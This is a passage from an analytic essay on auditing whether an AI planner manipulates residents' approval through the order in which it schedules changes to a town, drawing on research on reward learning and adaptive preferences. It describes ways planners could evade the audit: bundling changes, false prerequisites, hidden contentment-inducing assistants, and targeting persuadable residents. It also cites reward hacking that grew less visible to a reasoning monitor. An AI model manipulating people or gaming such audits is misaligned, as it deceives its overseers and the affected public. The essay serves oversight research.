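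The orders can be ranked without assuming that planners choose at random, a point *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) makes about the people who draw electoral maps. But the figures of one in six and one in 180 hold only if planners do choose at random, and real planners consider other things, such as cost. The order that people like best may also be the cheapest.

### An order chosen without regard to approval

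Evaluators can check for steering by asking someone else to choose an order on cost and safety alone. This blind chooser, who could be an engineer or a separate AI system, gets the constraints, the building costs and the risks, but no forecasts of how people will react. Evaluators can also replace the names of the changes with codes, because anyone who reads "congestion charge" can guess that drivers will object.

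If the blind chooser picks the planner's order, that order has a good innocent explanation. If it picks a different one, evaluators can ask what the planner gave up to get its order. Suppose 12 of the town's 180 orders cost within 2% of the cheapest and are equally safe. If the planner's order is one of them and has the highest approval of the 12, luck would give that result one time in 12, so it is much weaker evidence of steering than ranking first of 180. But if the planner's order costs £3 million more than any of the 12 and is no safer, the planner needs to explain the extra cost.

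Complete blindness is hard to achieve. The revenue from the charge depends on how many people keep driving, and protests can delay construction. Evaluators could provide traffic forecasts and leave out predictions of approval, but the two are related. Before anyone proposes an order, evaluators should write down what the blind chooser may see.

A related idea is to build the planner so that it has no incentive to steer. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to train a system without rewarding it for results it gets by changing people's preferences. The system calculates each action's reward as if preferences had developed as they would have after some default action. In the town, such a planner would score every order as if residents' values had followed the default course, so an order couldn't score higher by winning people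 over.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that their system can still change preferences as a side effect. They consider this safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. The blind chooser's order may also please or anger people by accident. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) reports a similar problem in Pennsylvania, where maps drawn without regard to party put Democrats at a significant disadvantage because of where voters live. A neutral process doesn't guarantee a fair result, so the blind order can be useful for detecting steering without being the order the town should follow.

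### Guaranteeing approval

A more direct test is whether the planner would keep its order if approval no longer depended on it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use roughly this test to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome if it would find some other action just as good were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

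In the town example, evaluators could tell the planner that 67.5% of residents will approve regardless of the order. If they have access to the planner's scoring system, they could set predicted approval to 67.5% for every order and leave the costs and traffic forecasts unchanged. If the planner then switches to a cheaper order, approval was part of its reason for choosing the original one. Evaluators should run the planner many times with and without this change, because a planner that rates several orders equally may switch between them by chance.

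Ward and colleagues tried this kind of test on GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By this definition, then, one of the model's aims was to get an ambulance to the user.

The test can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user. More plausibly, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Telling a planner that approval is guaranteed could similarly make it suspect a test, or conclude that residents don't care about the plan.

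A planner can also pass because it learned to steer as a habit. Ward and colleagues discuss a system trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the system ignored the coin and kept heading right. By their test, it didn't intend to get the coin, even though training had rewarded it for doing so. A planner rewarded for approval in training might likewise learn to always put benefits before burdens, and keep doing so when approval is guaranteed. The ranking test over many plans can detect such a habit because it depends only on the orders the planner chooses and how people respond.

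### What each pattern justifies

The checks can point to more than one cause. For example, a gap may shrink by half when residents get the same facts, while the other half may last for years. Evaluators should then report how much of the gap each check removed.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Districts with the same order differ as much as districts with different orders | Chance | Collect more data before drawing a conclusion |
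| Votes on single steps differ, but people judge the whole finished town alike | Binding commitments, tactical voting or substitution | Judge the plan as a whole, and don't claim that values changed |
| The gap closes when both groups have the same facts | Learning, or approval that relied on ignorance | Inform everyone before they vote, and check which group moved |
| The gap closes with time | Fresh resentment, or less time to adjust | Delay the final verdict and any permanent decision |
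| The gap lasts, but the blind chooser picks the planner's order | Order dependence without good evidence of steering | Don't accuse the planner, but don't rely on approval from one order; someone must still decide whose verdict counts |
| The gap lasts, and the planner's order ranks near the top of many, costs more for no other benefit, and changes when approval is guaranteed | Steering through sequence | Set aside the approval it produced, take the choice of order away from the planner and review its other plans |

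## When all orders agree: why a pass is not a clearance

Someone may have steered the residents even if every order ends in approval. An audit varies only the order of the changes, so it can't detect an influence that works equally well in every order. This limit would remain even if evaluators could test every order on real people with no sampling error.

### Influence that every order contains

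Suppose the planner adds a fourth change to the town's plan, in which the council gives every resident a personal AI assistant that gradually makes them content with whatever they have. Four changes have 24 possible orders, and all 24 include the assistant. By the time evaluators ask, everyone approves of the finished town, so the plan passes. It would also pass if the council had cancelled the buses and paved over the market, because the assistant would have made residents content with that too.

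The audit misses the assistant because its effect lasts, whereas a one-off boost would be easier to catch. In the constant-pull model, suppose the fourth change raises support to 1 on the day it happens and does nothing afterwards. If it comes last, support ends at 1. If it comes first, followed by the buses, the square and the charge, support falls to 0.95, then 0.775, then 0.4875, and the plan fails. The audit would then show that approval depended on when residents got the boost.

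*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that appears to serve people's wishes while shaping those wishes towards its own ends through long interaction. This can happen without any developer intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. It also says that there is limited evidence on how far models' ability to do this will grow, and cites a study in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a small effect that could still decide a close vote.

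Residents may not notice such influence. In the experiment in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated their AI agents similarly whether or not the agents were manipulative. Asking residents whether they trust their assistants would therefore be a weak check.

### Averages that hide reversals

An audit can also miss an effect of order itself. Suppose 50 of a town's 100 residents approve only if the buses come first, and the other 50 approve only if the charge comes first. Approval is 50% with either order, even though every resident's verdict depends on the order.

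The same thing can happen when a plan clearly passes. If 60 in 100 approve after each order, as few as 20 might approve after both. In that case, 40 would approve only after the first order and the other 40 only after the second.

Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?* that, even with unlimited data, experiments can generally only put upper and lower limits on how many people switch, because nobody can observe the same person under both treatments. If a share *p* of people approve after the first order and a share *q* after the second, the share who approve only after the first is at least *p* − *q* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*.

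Applying these limits to separate groups can narrow the range a lot. Suppose half the town drives and half rides the bus. Here are two ways to get 50% approval after both orders:

| | Drivers who approve, buses first / charge first | Riders who approve, buses first / charge first | Residents who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable groups | 10% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 0–20% |
| Reversed groups | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 80–100% |

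Such reversals let a planner choose who approves. If drivers are more likely to take the council to court, the planner can pick the order that wins them over, and the overall approval rate won't show it. Evaluators should report results for groups chosen in advance, but this takes more people because each group needs a large enough sample.

With simulated residents, evaluators can put the same person through both orders and count the switches. But the count depends on the simulator getting individuals right, which Peng and colleagues' digital twins did poorly.

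An average can also hide influence aimed at a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom would reward harmful behaviour. In therapy-like conversations, a model learned to recognise those users from contextual cues and behaved normally with most of the others. If half the town would approve of a plan without being influenced and the pass mark is 53%, a planner needs to win over only three residents in 100.

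### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more precise way to describe what a pass leaves open. The paper studies an AI agent that learns what its goal should be while it acts, so its actions can affect which goal it learns. In an order audit, the planner is the agent, choosing an order is its action, and the residents' verdict is what it learns.

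A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't shift the result it should expect. Write *h* for everything the agent does and observes, and *e*(*h*) for the average of the goals it might have after *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(*h* | *π*) *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy *π* the agent could follow, at whatever point it starts.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world. This means that each possible world *w* has its own fixed probabilities for the goals *R*, and that

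P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) P(*w* | *h*)

The agent's experience can then change its beliefs about which world it is in, but it can't change which goal is right in that world. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, so the child would gain by hearing "banker". Whether the child can influence the result depends on what the parents would say:

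| What the parents would say | Type of process | Equivalent in an order audit |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Every order reveals a verdict that was already settled |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | The planner can't predict which order will win approval, but the order can still decide the verdict |
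| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The planner can choose the verdict by choosing the order |

In the second case, the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But half the time the parents would disagree, and then the child's choice of parent decides the career. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child accepts the answer of whichever parent they ask, so for the process to be uninfluenceable, both answers would have to be the one right goal in that world, and no fact about that world can make that true.

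The town with 50 residents on each side has the same structure. A resident picked at random has a 50% chance of approving after either order, even though the order determines whether each resident approves. An audit that compares average approval can therefore show, at best, that the order doesn't change the expected result.

This can matter even if the planner isn't trying to influence anyone. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid where the father stood closer than the mother. In the second case, the agent learned to ask the father because it was quicker. If the mother's answer was the correct one, the agent's true expected reward was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that treated only her answer as correct. A planner that picks the easiest order could likewise get a verdict that another order would have reversed.

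Their chess example shows that an unriggable process can go completely wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses.

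The equivalent in the town would be a plan that leaves the approval rate unchanged but reverses who approves, so that the residents it harms endorse it and the ones it helps reject it. If this happened in every order, the plan would pass the audit. Evaluators could check for this reversal by comparing residents' verdicts with facts that don't depend on opinion, such as whose journeys got longer.

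Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected goals, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. Passing the audit still doesn't show that a process is safe, because the two processes lead to the same best behaviour, and the chess agent would still lose on purpose.

Both definitions also cover everything the agent could do, while an audit varies only the order of a fixed list of changes. With the contentment assistants, each resident's verdict is the same after every order, but it still depends on the planner's decision to include the assistants.

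### Ways to pass without deserving to

A planner can also get a plan through the audit by controlling what evaluators can compare. In the constant-pull model, two of the town's six orders fail: "buses, square, charge" and "square, buses, charge". The planner can hide both without changing what the council will build.

One way is to bundle the charge and the buses into a single "transport package" in which the charge starts first. That leaves only two orders. Support ends at 0.60 if the package comes before the square and at 0.625 if it comes after, so the plan passes.

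The obvious countermeasure is to have someone else draw up the list of changes, but that gives them a lot of power over the result. The same problem arises in American law, where citizens in 24 states can propose laws for a referendum and 18 of those states require each proposal to cover only one subject. Marshfield (2026) explains in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* that any two provisions can count as one subject under a broad enough description, or as two under a narrow one. For example, Florida's supreme court rejected a proposed right to choose one's health care provider because it restricted both laws and private contracts.

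Marshfield cites a study of more than 700 votes by appeal judges in such cases. When judges enforced the rule aggressively, the best predictor of their votes was how well the proposal matched their politics. The town's test for separate changes is more concrete, since it depends on whether the council could delay one change while going ahead with the other. But a list-maker could still split up a plan they disliked and leave a favoured one whole. Two people could draw up lists independently, and evaluators could use the finer division wherever the lists differ, though they would then have more orders to test. Marshfield also suggests that courts divide broad proposals into separate questions instead of striking them down, and evaluators can likewise divide a bundle instead of rejecting it.

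A plan's flexibility score doesn't prove that the plan contains no bundles. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) use a common score, the share of pairs of steps that a plan leaves unordered. Grouping steps into blocks raised the average score from 0.247 to 0.339 across 3,345 plans, although steps from separate blocks can't be interleaved. The town's transport package and a plan that only requires the charge to come before the buses both leave two of the three pairs unordered, but the package allows two orders and the other plan allows three.

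That requirement could be false. Suppose the planner says the charge must come before the buses because its revenue will pay for them. The three remaining orders end at 0.60, 0.625 and 0.675, and all pass. With enough such requirements, only one order would remain, and the plan would pass because there would be nothing to compare it with.

Planning software can remove some false prerequisites. One method that Islam and colleagues describe keeps an ordering only if it has a causal reason, and recognises three kinds:

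- One step provides something that a later step needs, as the cameras do for the charge.
- A step would destroy something that another step needs first. If builders can reach the delivery lane only through the square, they have to finish it before the square closes.
- A step would undo another's work if it came between that work and its use. Workers should dig up the square before they paint the market stalls' places on it, not after.

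Finding the least constrained version of a plan can be slow. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 2011) compares three standards for making a plan less constrained and shows that only the weakest is tractable in general. This difficulty matters more for plans with hundreds of steps than for a town's plan with a dozen.

A worse problem is that the software relies on someone's description of what each step needs. In *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy*, Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) study plans that break large tasks into smaller ones. Their methods treat any ordering that comes from the breakdown as mandatory, and removed only about 10% of the ordering constraints across 71 problems. Many of the others may have been necessary, but this kind of check would not catch a false prerequisite that a planner wrote into the breakdown. Evaluators therefore have to question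 the reasons for the ordering, for example by asking whether the council could borrow the money for the buses. Answering that takes financial expertise, and the loan would cost interest.

The planner could also propose only endpoints that people approve of whatever the order of changes. This is often what the town would want, but a popular endpoint can include something that serves the planner and that residents barely notice, such as a 20-year contract for the planning AI to run the buses. The planner might also drop a better plan because people's approval of it depended on the order. Evaluators can ask a second planner for alternatives and require the first to submit its rejected drafts. They then have to compare more plans on grounds other than approval, and people will disagree about those grounds.

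Finally, planners may learn to beat the audit. Google found a similar problem with monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score through an unintended shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that put pressure on that reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who monitored only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking.

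Something similar could happen if developers reward planners for passing audits. Suppose 40 of 100 plans are sound and 60 contain steering. At first, 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the steered plans pass, so 36 of the 42 passing plans are sound. If planners then learn to get 70% of the steered plans through the same audit, 78 plans pass, and fewer than half of them (36) are sound.

Developers can avoid using audit results as a reward in training. Evaluators can keep some details secret until the verdict, such as which orders and groups they will compare. They can also limit resubmissions, because if each steered draft has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten independent drafts will pass about 65% of the time. But secrecy stops residents from checking the audit in advance, and a limit on resubmissions also hurts honest planners who want to fix a real fault.

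### What a pass is worth and what to add to it

A genuine pass is still useful. It rules out one way of influencing people that is particularly hard to spot, because every change on a list can be harmless while their order sways people towards approval. A planner that can't gain approval through the order has to influence people through the content of the plan. A year of personalised messages to residents, for example, would need a budget, a contractor and a line in the document, all of which other reviewers can examine.

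This defence depends on the list being complete. A planner that also answers residents' questions every day could influence them through its answers without listing those conversations as a change. Evaluators should therefore count the planner's own contact with residents as part of the plan, or have someone else handle it.

Evaluators should also test the plan without the changes most likely to act on opinion. Take a milder plan under the fixed-shift model, where support starts at 0.4. The buses add 0.05, the charge subtracts 0.1, the square adds 0.05, and a temporary publicity campaign adds 0.15. Support ends at 0.55 in all 24 orders, so the plan passes. The campaign doesn't change the finished town, so evaluators can drop it and still ask about the same endpoint. Without it, support ends at 0.40 and the plan fails. The campaign might have informed people or manipulated them, so evaluators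 would then need to check what it told them.

Dropping one change at a time isn't always enough. If the plan contains two such campaigns, support ends at 0.70, and dropping either one still leaves it at 0.55. Only dropping both shows that the plan depends on them.

The contentment assistants need a different test because they remain part of the finished town, and removing them would change the endpoint. Evaluators could give the assistants to a small group of volunteers and then make something plainly worse, for example by cancelling a useful bus for a month. If the volunteers are as content as before, their approval of the finished town is no evidence that the town is good.

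A pass also needs a comparison with what people would have thought without the plan. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent instructed to maximise whatever reward people will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the message itself. If it is instead instructed to maximise the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, tampering with the envelope wouldn't increase that reward. For the town, evaluators could ask residents of similar towns that haven't adopted the plan to judge the same endpoint. Those residents wouldn't have lived with the plan, so a gap between their judgments and those of the plan's own residents wouldn't prove manipulation. But if they reject an endpoint that the plan's own residents unanimously endorse, evaluators should find out what changed the latter's minds before the council counts their approval in the plan's favour.

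## When values depend on the path: who should judge and who should choose the order

Suppose evaluators run every check on the town, and residents who had the buses first still approve of the finished town while residents who had the charge first still reject it. Both groups know the same facts, and neither changes its mind over the following years. Asking them again won't help, because each group is sincerely judging by its own values. The evaluators know that the order matters, but they can't tell from the survey data which group to believe.

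A rule against every plan whose verdict depends on the order would forbid a lot of education. Someone who takes music lessons before hearing a season of string quartets may come to love quartets, but someone who hears the season first may be so bored that the lessons never win them over. Few people would say that a teacher who starts with the lessons is manipulating the student. The rule would also forbid many social reforms. A government might retrain miners before it closes their mine because it knows they would be too bitter to accept the same result if the mine closed first.

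Evaluators can't simply side with whichever values last, either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a persuasive chatbot pushed some people towards stricter moral judgments and others towards more lenient ones, and the shifts persisted. A value can therefore last simply because somebody instilled it.

### Von Weizsäcker's theory of adaptive preferences

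In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist von Weizsäcker (2013) compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length changes with the table. He argues that the rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed. His theory therefore starts with a rule for how preferences change.

Suppose anyone who lives with an option long enough acquires settled preferences that depend only on that option. In the formal model, each option is a basket of goods. Preferences are *adaptive* if anyone who prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x* still prefers *y* to *x* once they are used to *y*. Fixed preferences are a special case. People with adaptive preferences can also prefer *x* while used to *x* and *y* while used to *y*, so the council can't decide whether to change the town from adaptiveness alone.

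Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, contrasts adaptive preferences with *anti-adaptive* ones, where people value an option less once they have it. Someone with anti-adaptive preferences enjoys change for its own sake, and a series of welcome changes could lead them back to where they started.

Von Weizsäcker compares distant options using *improvement sequences*, in which people get used to each option and then prefer the next one to it. In his Improvement Axiom, he assumes that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying put, even knowing that their preferences will change, provided they expect never to return to the start. This is the only place in the theory where he compares different sets of preferences.

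Adaptive preferences alone don't rule out going in circles, as von Weizsäcker shows with three abstract options. In the town, they could be three uses for the market square:

| What residents are used to | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | Market | Car park | Garden |
| Market | Garden | Market | Car park |
| Garden | Car park | Garden | Market |

These preferences are adaptive. For example, residents who are used to the car park prefer the market, and they still prefer it to the car park once they have it. But then they want the garden, and after they get that, they want the car park back. A council could rebuild the square three times, with everyone's approval each time, and end up with the original car park.

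Von Weizsäcker's first theorem says that adaptive preferences rule out such circles under three further assumptions. The first is continuity: a small enough change in the options or in people's preferences never reverses a clear preference. The second is that people always want more of every good. The third, regularity, limits how the preferences of different people can cross. With more than two goods, it also requires that anyone who can improve from *x* to *z* through *y* can do so through some mixture of *x* and *z*. The theorem doesn't apply to the three squares because the council offers nothing in between them.

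The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a simpler case. Write *U*(*x*, *y*) for the rating that people used to *y* give to *x*, and assume that nobody rates an option higher than the people who are used to it. For an improvement sequence from *a* to *b* to *c*,

*U*(*a*, *a*) < *U*(*b*, *a*) ≤ *U*(*b*, *b*) < *U*(*c*, *b*) ≤ *U*(*c*, *c*)

The strict inequalities hold because people welcome each step when they take it. The others hold because getting used to an option can't lower its rating. The rating people give their own situation therefore rises with every step, so they can never return to *a*. This version assumes that ratings by people with different preferences are comparable, an assumption the full theorem doesn't need.

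The second theorem assumes that improvement sequences avoid circles, along with continuity and the desire for more. It also assumes that what people buy in the long run depends only on their budget and the prices they face, not on the preferences they started with. There is then an index of progress *V*, independent of what anyone is used to, such that *V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. The theorem also implies that preferences are adaptive, so von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, can state that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

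A plan has to meet a much weaker condition under this theory than in an order audit. The finished town ranks above the old one if there is even one order in which residents get used to each change and then welcome the next. Other orders end in anger, but that doesn't affect the ranking, because no series of welcome changes leads from the finished town back to the old one. But the town's changes are discrete, like the three squares, so the council can't assume that the theorems apply.

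The basic theory also does not easily explain the gap in the town. In that theory, people's preferences eventually depend only on their current situation. Since every order ends in the same town, all residents should eventually agree.

### Different stable points and the advertising test

Von Weizsäcker admits people may settle at different stable points depending on where they began. In his example, someone with a fixed budget can settle on either of two baskets, A or B. B ranks higher on the index, but a person at A has adapted to A, and every small change they can afford looks worse. An improvement sequence from A to B exists, but following it means first spending more than the budget allows. He says he can derive the index in this case, at least for two goods, but he doesn't give the proof.

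This version fits the town better if we treat the finished town as the budget and residents' daily habits as the basket. Many residents may keep driving and resent paying if the charge comes first, but ride the bus and enjoy the square if the buses come first. Neither group wants to live like the other. A driver might still switch by borrowing money for taxis and bus fares, coming to prefer life without a car, then selling the car and repaying the loan. But few people would try this without knowing how it would end.

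Von Weizsäcker thinks whole countries get stuck in the same way. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care. He suspects that the three systems rank differently on his index, which would mean that two of the countries could improve by switching. But he doubts that voters in any of them would agree to switch.

Von Weizsäcker uses the possibility of getting stuck to judge advertising. Economists who regarded persuasive advertising as waste assumed that people's true preferences were the ones they had before they saw it. He asks why the earlier preferences should be the true ones, since introducing a new product also changes what people want. He proposes that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people at a stable point that is worse than the one they would otherwise have reached. Cigarette advertising might fail this test if it keeps someone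 smoking who would otherwise have ended up content without cigarettes.

Applied to the town, the test depends on where an order leaves residents, not on why the planner chose it. If riding the bus ranks above driving, an order that puts the buses first passes, even if the planner chose it only to win approval. An order that left people stuck driving and resentful would be suspect even if the planner had no such motive. The council could therefore use the test to determine which of two disagreeing groups had settled into the better way of life. But the test requires the index, and a planner that supplied the index could rank its own preferred way of life at the top.

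### Objections to the theory

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on the theory, the economist Vanberg accepts that people often come to value what they have chosen before. But he finds the Improvement Axiom implausible for habits such as drinking and smoking. A smoker might at the start refuse the whole path to twenty cigarettes a day, yet welcome each extra cigarette along the way.

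Vanberg also questions one of von Weizsäcker's arguments that preferences are adaptive, namely that anti-adaptive preferences would make human behaviour unpredictable and institutions unstable. Vanberg replies that much behaviour is unpredictable and institutions change all the time, and that other theories, which are neither adaptive nor anti-adaptive, could also explain the stability that exists.

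His most serious objection is that the index could justify coercion. Suppose residents would reject the finished town today but would accept it after a series of smaller steps. If the index shows what is truly better for them, a council could skip the steps and impose the result, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Vanberg contrasts this with *choice individualism*, the view that people should make their own choices regardless of which option is better for them, which doesn't require a single correct ranking.

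This protects residents from a planner that claims to know their true interests, but it doesn't resolve a failed audit, because what residents choose would still depend on the order of the changes. Respecting their choice doesn't settle who should pick that order.

Adaptation can also hide a loss, so contentment with a limited life is weak evidence that the life is good. Von Weizsäcker compares his idea to what the philosopher Jon Elster called "sour grapes", the tendency to think less of things we can't have. People in a village that has never had a bus may say they don't care about visiting the centre. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on preferences that adapt to the options available, and notes that the surroundings people adapt to can be oppressive or addictive.

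### Learning and genuine value change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate two kinds of change that a survey would record in the same way. In the first, people's underlying values stay the same, but they learn that the bus is quicker than they thought or that they enjoy walking to it. An AI system can then aim for what people would want if they knew more. The same approach may extend to reflection, where the system works out what people would conclude if they thought harder.

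In the second kind, the values themselves change, through drift, a deliberate decision or a transformative experience. The new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. A resident who once valued privacy above everything may come to value company more, without having been mistaken before. The planner can't use more information to determine which outlook to serve.

In an audit, any gap that remains after both groups have the same facts may be a real change in values, but it could also come partly from facts that people understand only by living through them.

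*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for harmful patterns in real conversations with AI systems, gives working criteria for a similar distinction. It doesn't count a change of values as a distortion if correcting a factual mistake led to it naturally, or if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. These criteria could help reviewers examine how a planner talks with residents. But a skilled persuader could also produce that feeling of authenticity, so reviewers need evidence of how residents reflected.

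### Which self has authority

One view gives authority to residents as they are before the first change. The old objection to persuasive advertising relies on this view. Its main attraction is that the planner hasn't yet had a chance to shape the judges. On this view, a failed audit shows today's residents that one order of changes would leave them content and another resentful, and they can decide whether they want either. But they are judging a life they haven't lived, and treating their verdict as final would lock in their first opinions.

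The judges could be **the people who will live with the result**, since they will know what the finished town is like. Von Weizsäcker describes how companies, such as Apple under Steve Jobs, rely on this kind of later approval when they launch a product that most people would have rejected in advance but then buy in large numbers. But residents can't opt out of a closed square the way customers can refuse to buy a product. As with nudges, residents' approval may also exist only because the plan changed their values. A failed audit makes this worse, because there are two possible groups of later residents and the council's choice of order decides which will exist. If later residents are the judges, the council therefore chooses its own judges when it chooses the order.

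Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, would give some weight to the values of every self. In his own account of the book, he explains that after a long period deciding whether to adopt a child, he concluded that he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values.

The ratings used earlier to compare endorsement rules show how the weight given to earlier and later selves can change the result of a failed audit. Residents initially rated the finished town 5 and the rival without a charge 7. After the buses-first order, they rated the finished town 8 and the rival 7. After the charge-first order, they rated them 5 and 6. If earlier and later selves count equally, the rival wins after both orders, by 7 to 6.5 and by 6.5 to 5, so the verdict no longer depends on the order. If later selves get more than two-thirds of the total weight, the verdict depends on the order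 again, because the finished town wins after the buses-first order and loses after the charge-first order.

A planner that wanted the charge would therefore argue for giving later selves more weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it's hard to say how much past, present and future selves should count. They also object that treating someone as a collection of moments ignores what unites those moments into one person. A failed audit raises a further difficulty because the buses-first and charge-first selves are alternatives. Only one of them will ever exist, so someone has to decide whether the other gets any weight.

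The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that anyone can settle such choices by imagining the outcome, because some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't tell what it would be like for them from their present values or from reading that most parents are happy. Paul suggests they can instead ask whether they want to find out who they would become.

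A resident could take the same attitude to a town without cars. But a failed audit shows that the resident could become at least two different people in the same finished town, depending on the order of the changes. It's therefore only fair to ask residents whether they want to find out if they are also asked by which route. Paul's point also means that evaluators can use forecasts to tell residents, for example, that 60% of them would approve, but not what approving would feel like.

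**Values people are trying to acquire.** Agnes Callard, another philosopher, describes *aspiration*, in which people work towards values they don't yet fully have. Someone who takes a music appreciation class may find the music dull and still want to come to love it. Their reason for attending comes partly from a value they only dimly grasp. So the teacher who starts with lessons isn't manipulating anyone, because the students came to be changed and the order helps them change.

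On this view, a failed audit is no objection to the plan if residents were already trying to become the kind of people it would make them. Perhaps many wanted to drive less and hoped that frequent buses would help. Evaluators could look for signs of this before the first change, such as people who had tried to give up their cars. But a planner could invent an aspiration for residents, and even a real one is rarely shared by a whole town, so some residents may never have wanted to change even if their neighbours did.

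Some philosophers judge a value by how the person came to hold it. For John Christman, a desire is roughly someone's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that prevents reflection, such as hypnosis or sustained pressure. Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, similarly proposes judging whether a value change is legitimate by how far the person determined it themselves. She also argues that preventing legitimate change can be a harm. An AI system that always serves the values people have already spelled out could make it harder for them to discover new ones.

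For both, a failed audit is a reason to investigate how each group came to its view. Evaluators could tell residents why the planner chose the order and how people judged the town after other orders, then ask whether they still hold their opinion. Some buses-first residents might feel used when they learn that the planner put the buses first to weaken their resistance. Others might call it a sensible way to help them adjust.

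This test may not settle the disagreement, because each group could accept its own history. Each group also reflects using the values that its order of changes gave it, so its reflection isn't independent of that order. Self-determination is also puzzling when values change. Someone might freely sign a contract that binds their later self, who then bitterly opposes it, and it isn't obvious which of the two is determining their own life. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, says that philosophers have hardly considered the questions that changing preferences raise for theories of autonomy.

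**The planner's conduct.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues focus on the role of the AI system rather than on people's preferences. In their account, a good assistant recognises that some options may not be comparable and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It helps the person make an informed choice and leaves room for their values to change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them.

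By this standard, a planner facing a failed audit should show the council every order with its costs and predicted effects, and say that it can't tell which result is best. If it quietly submits the order that wins approval, it has failed in its role, even if every resident later thanks it. The account gives less guidance on what the council should do next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that assisting one person is much easier to define than assisting many people with conflicting values. They want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards for AI systems, but the negotiators' values will also depend on their past.

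### Who should choose the order

None of these views entitles the planner to decide which values residents end up with. Even when nobody can say whose verdict is correct, the council can take the choice of order away from the planner in at least five ways.

The council could draw lots among the orders that are safe and affordable. The planner would then gain nothing from knowing which order wins people over. A lottery would also treat residents' possible later selves equally, because the buses-first and charge-first selves would each have a chance to exist, although they can't both exist.

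The drawback of drawing the order at random is that people have to live through the result. If the charge comes first, drivers may pay it for a year with no decent bus, and telling them that the order was chosen by chance is a poor explanation. A planner could also rig the draw by claiming false constraints on which orders are possible. Even a fair draw doesn't make the final verdict more reliable. If four of six orders end in approval, residents will probably approve, but the other two orders would still have ended in rejection.

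**Residents could vote on the order.** Before anything changes, they could see the forecasts for each order and choose one. The planner would then not be imposing an order on them, so a vote meets Ammann's criterion better than any other method here. It also gives people who hope to change a way to say so.

But residents would vote with the values they have now, and they may choose badly by their own later standards. Most people prefer benefits early and burdens late. In the constant-pull model, the order "buses, square, charge" gives them that and ends with support of 0.41, the lowest of the six orders. Forecasts may not help much, since few people in Manchester knew that better public transport would come before the charge.

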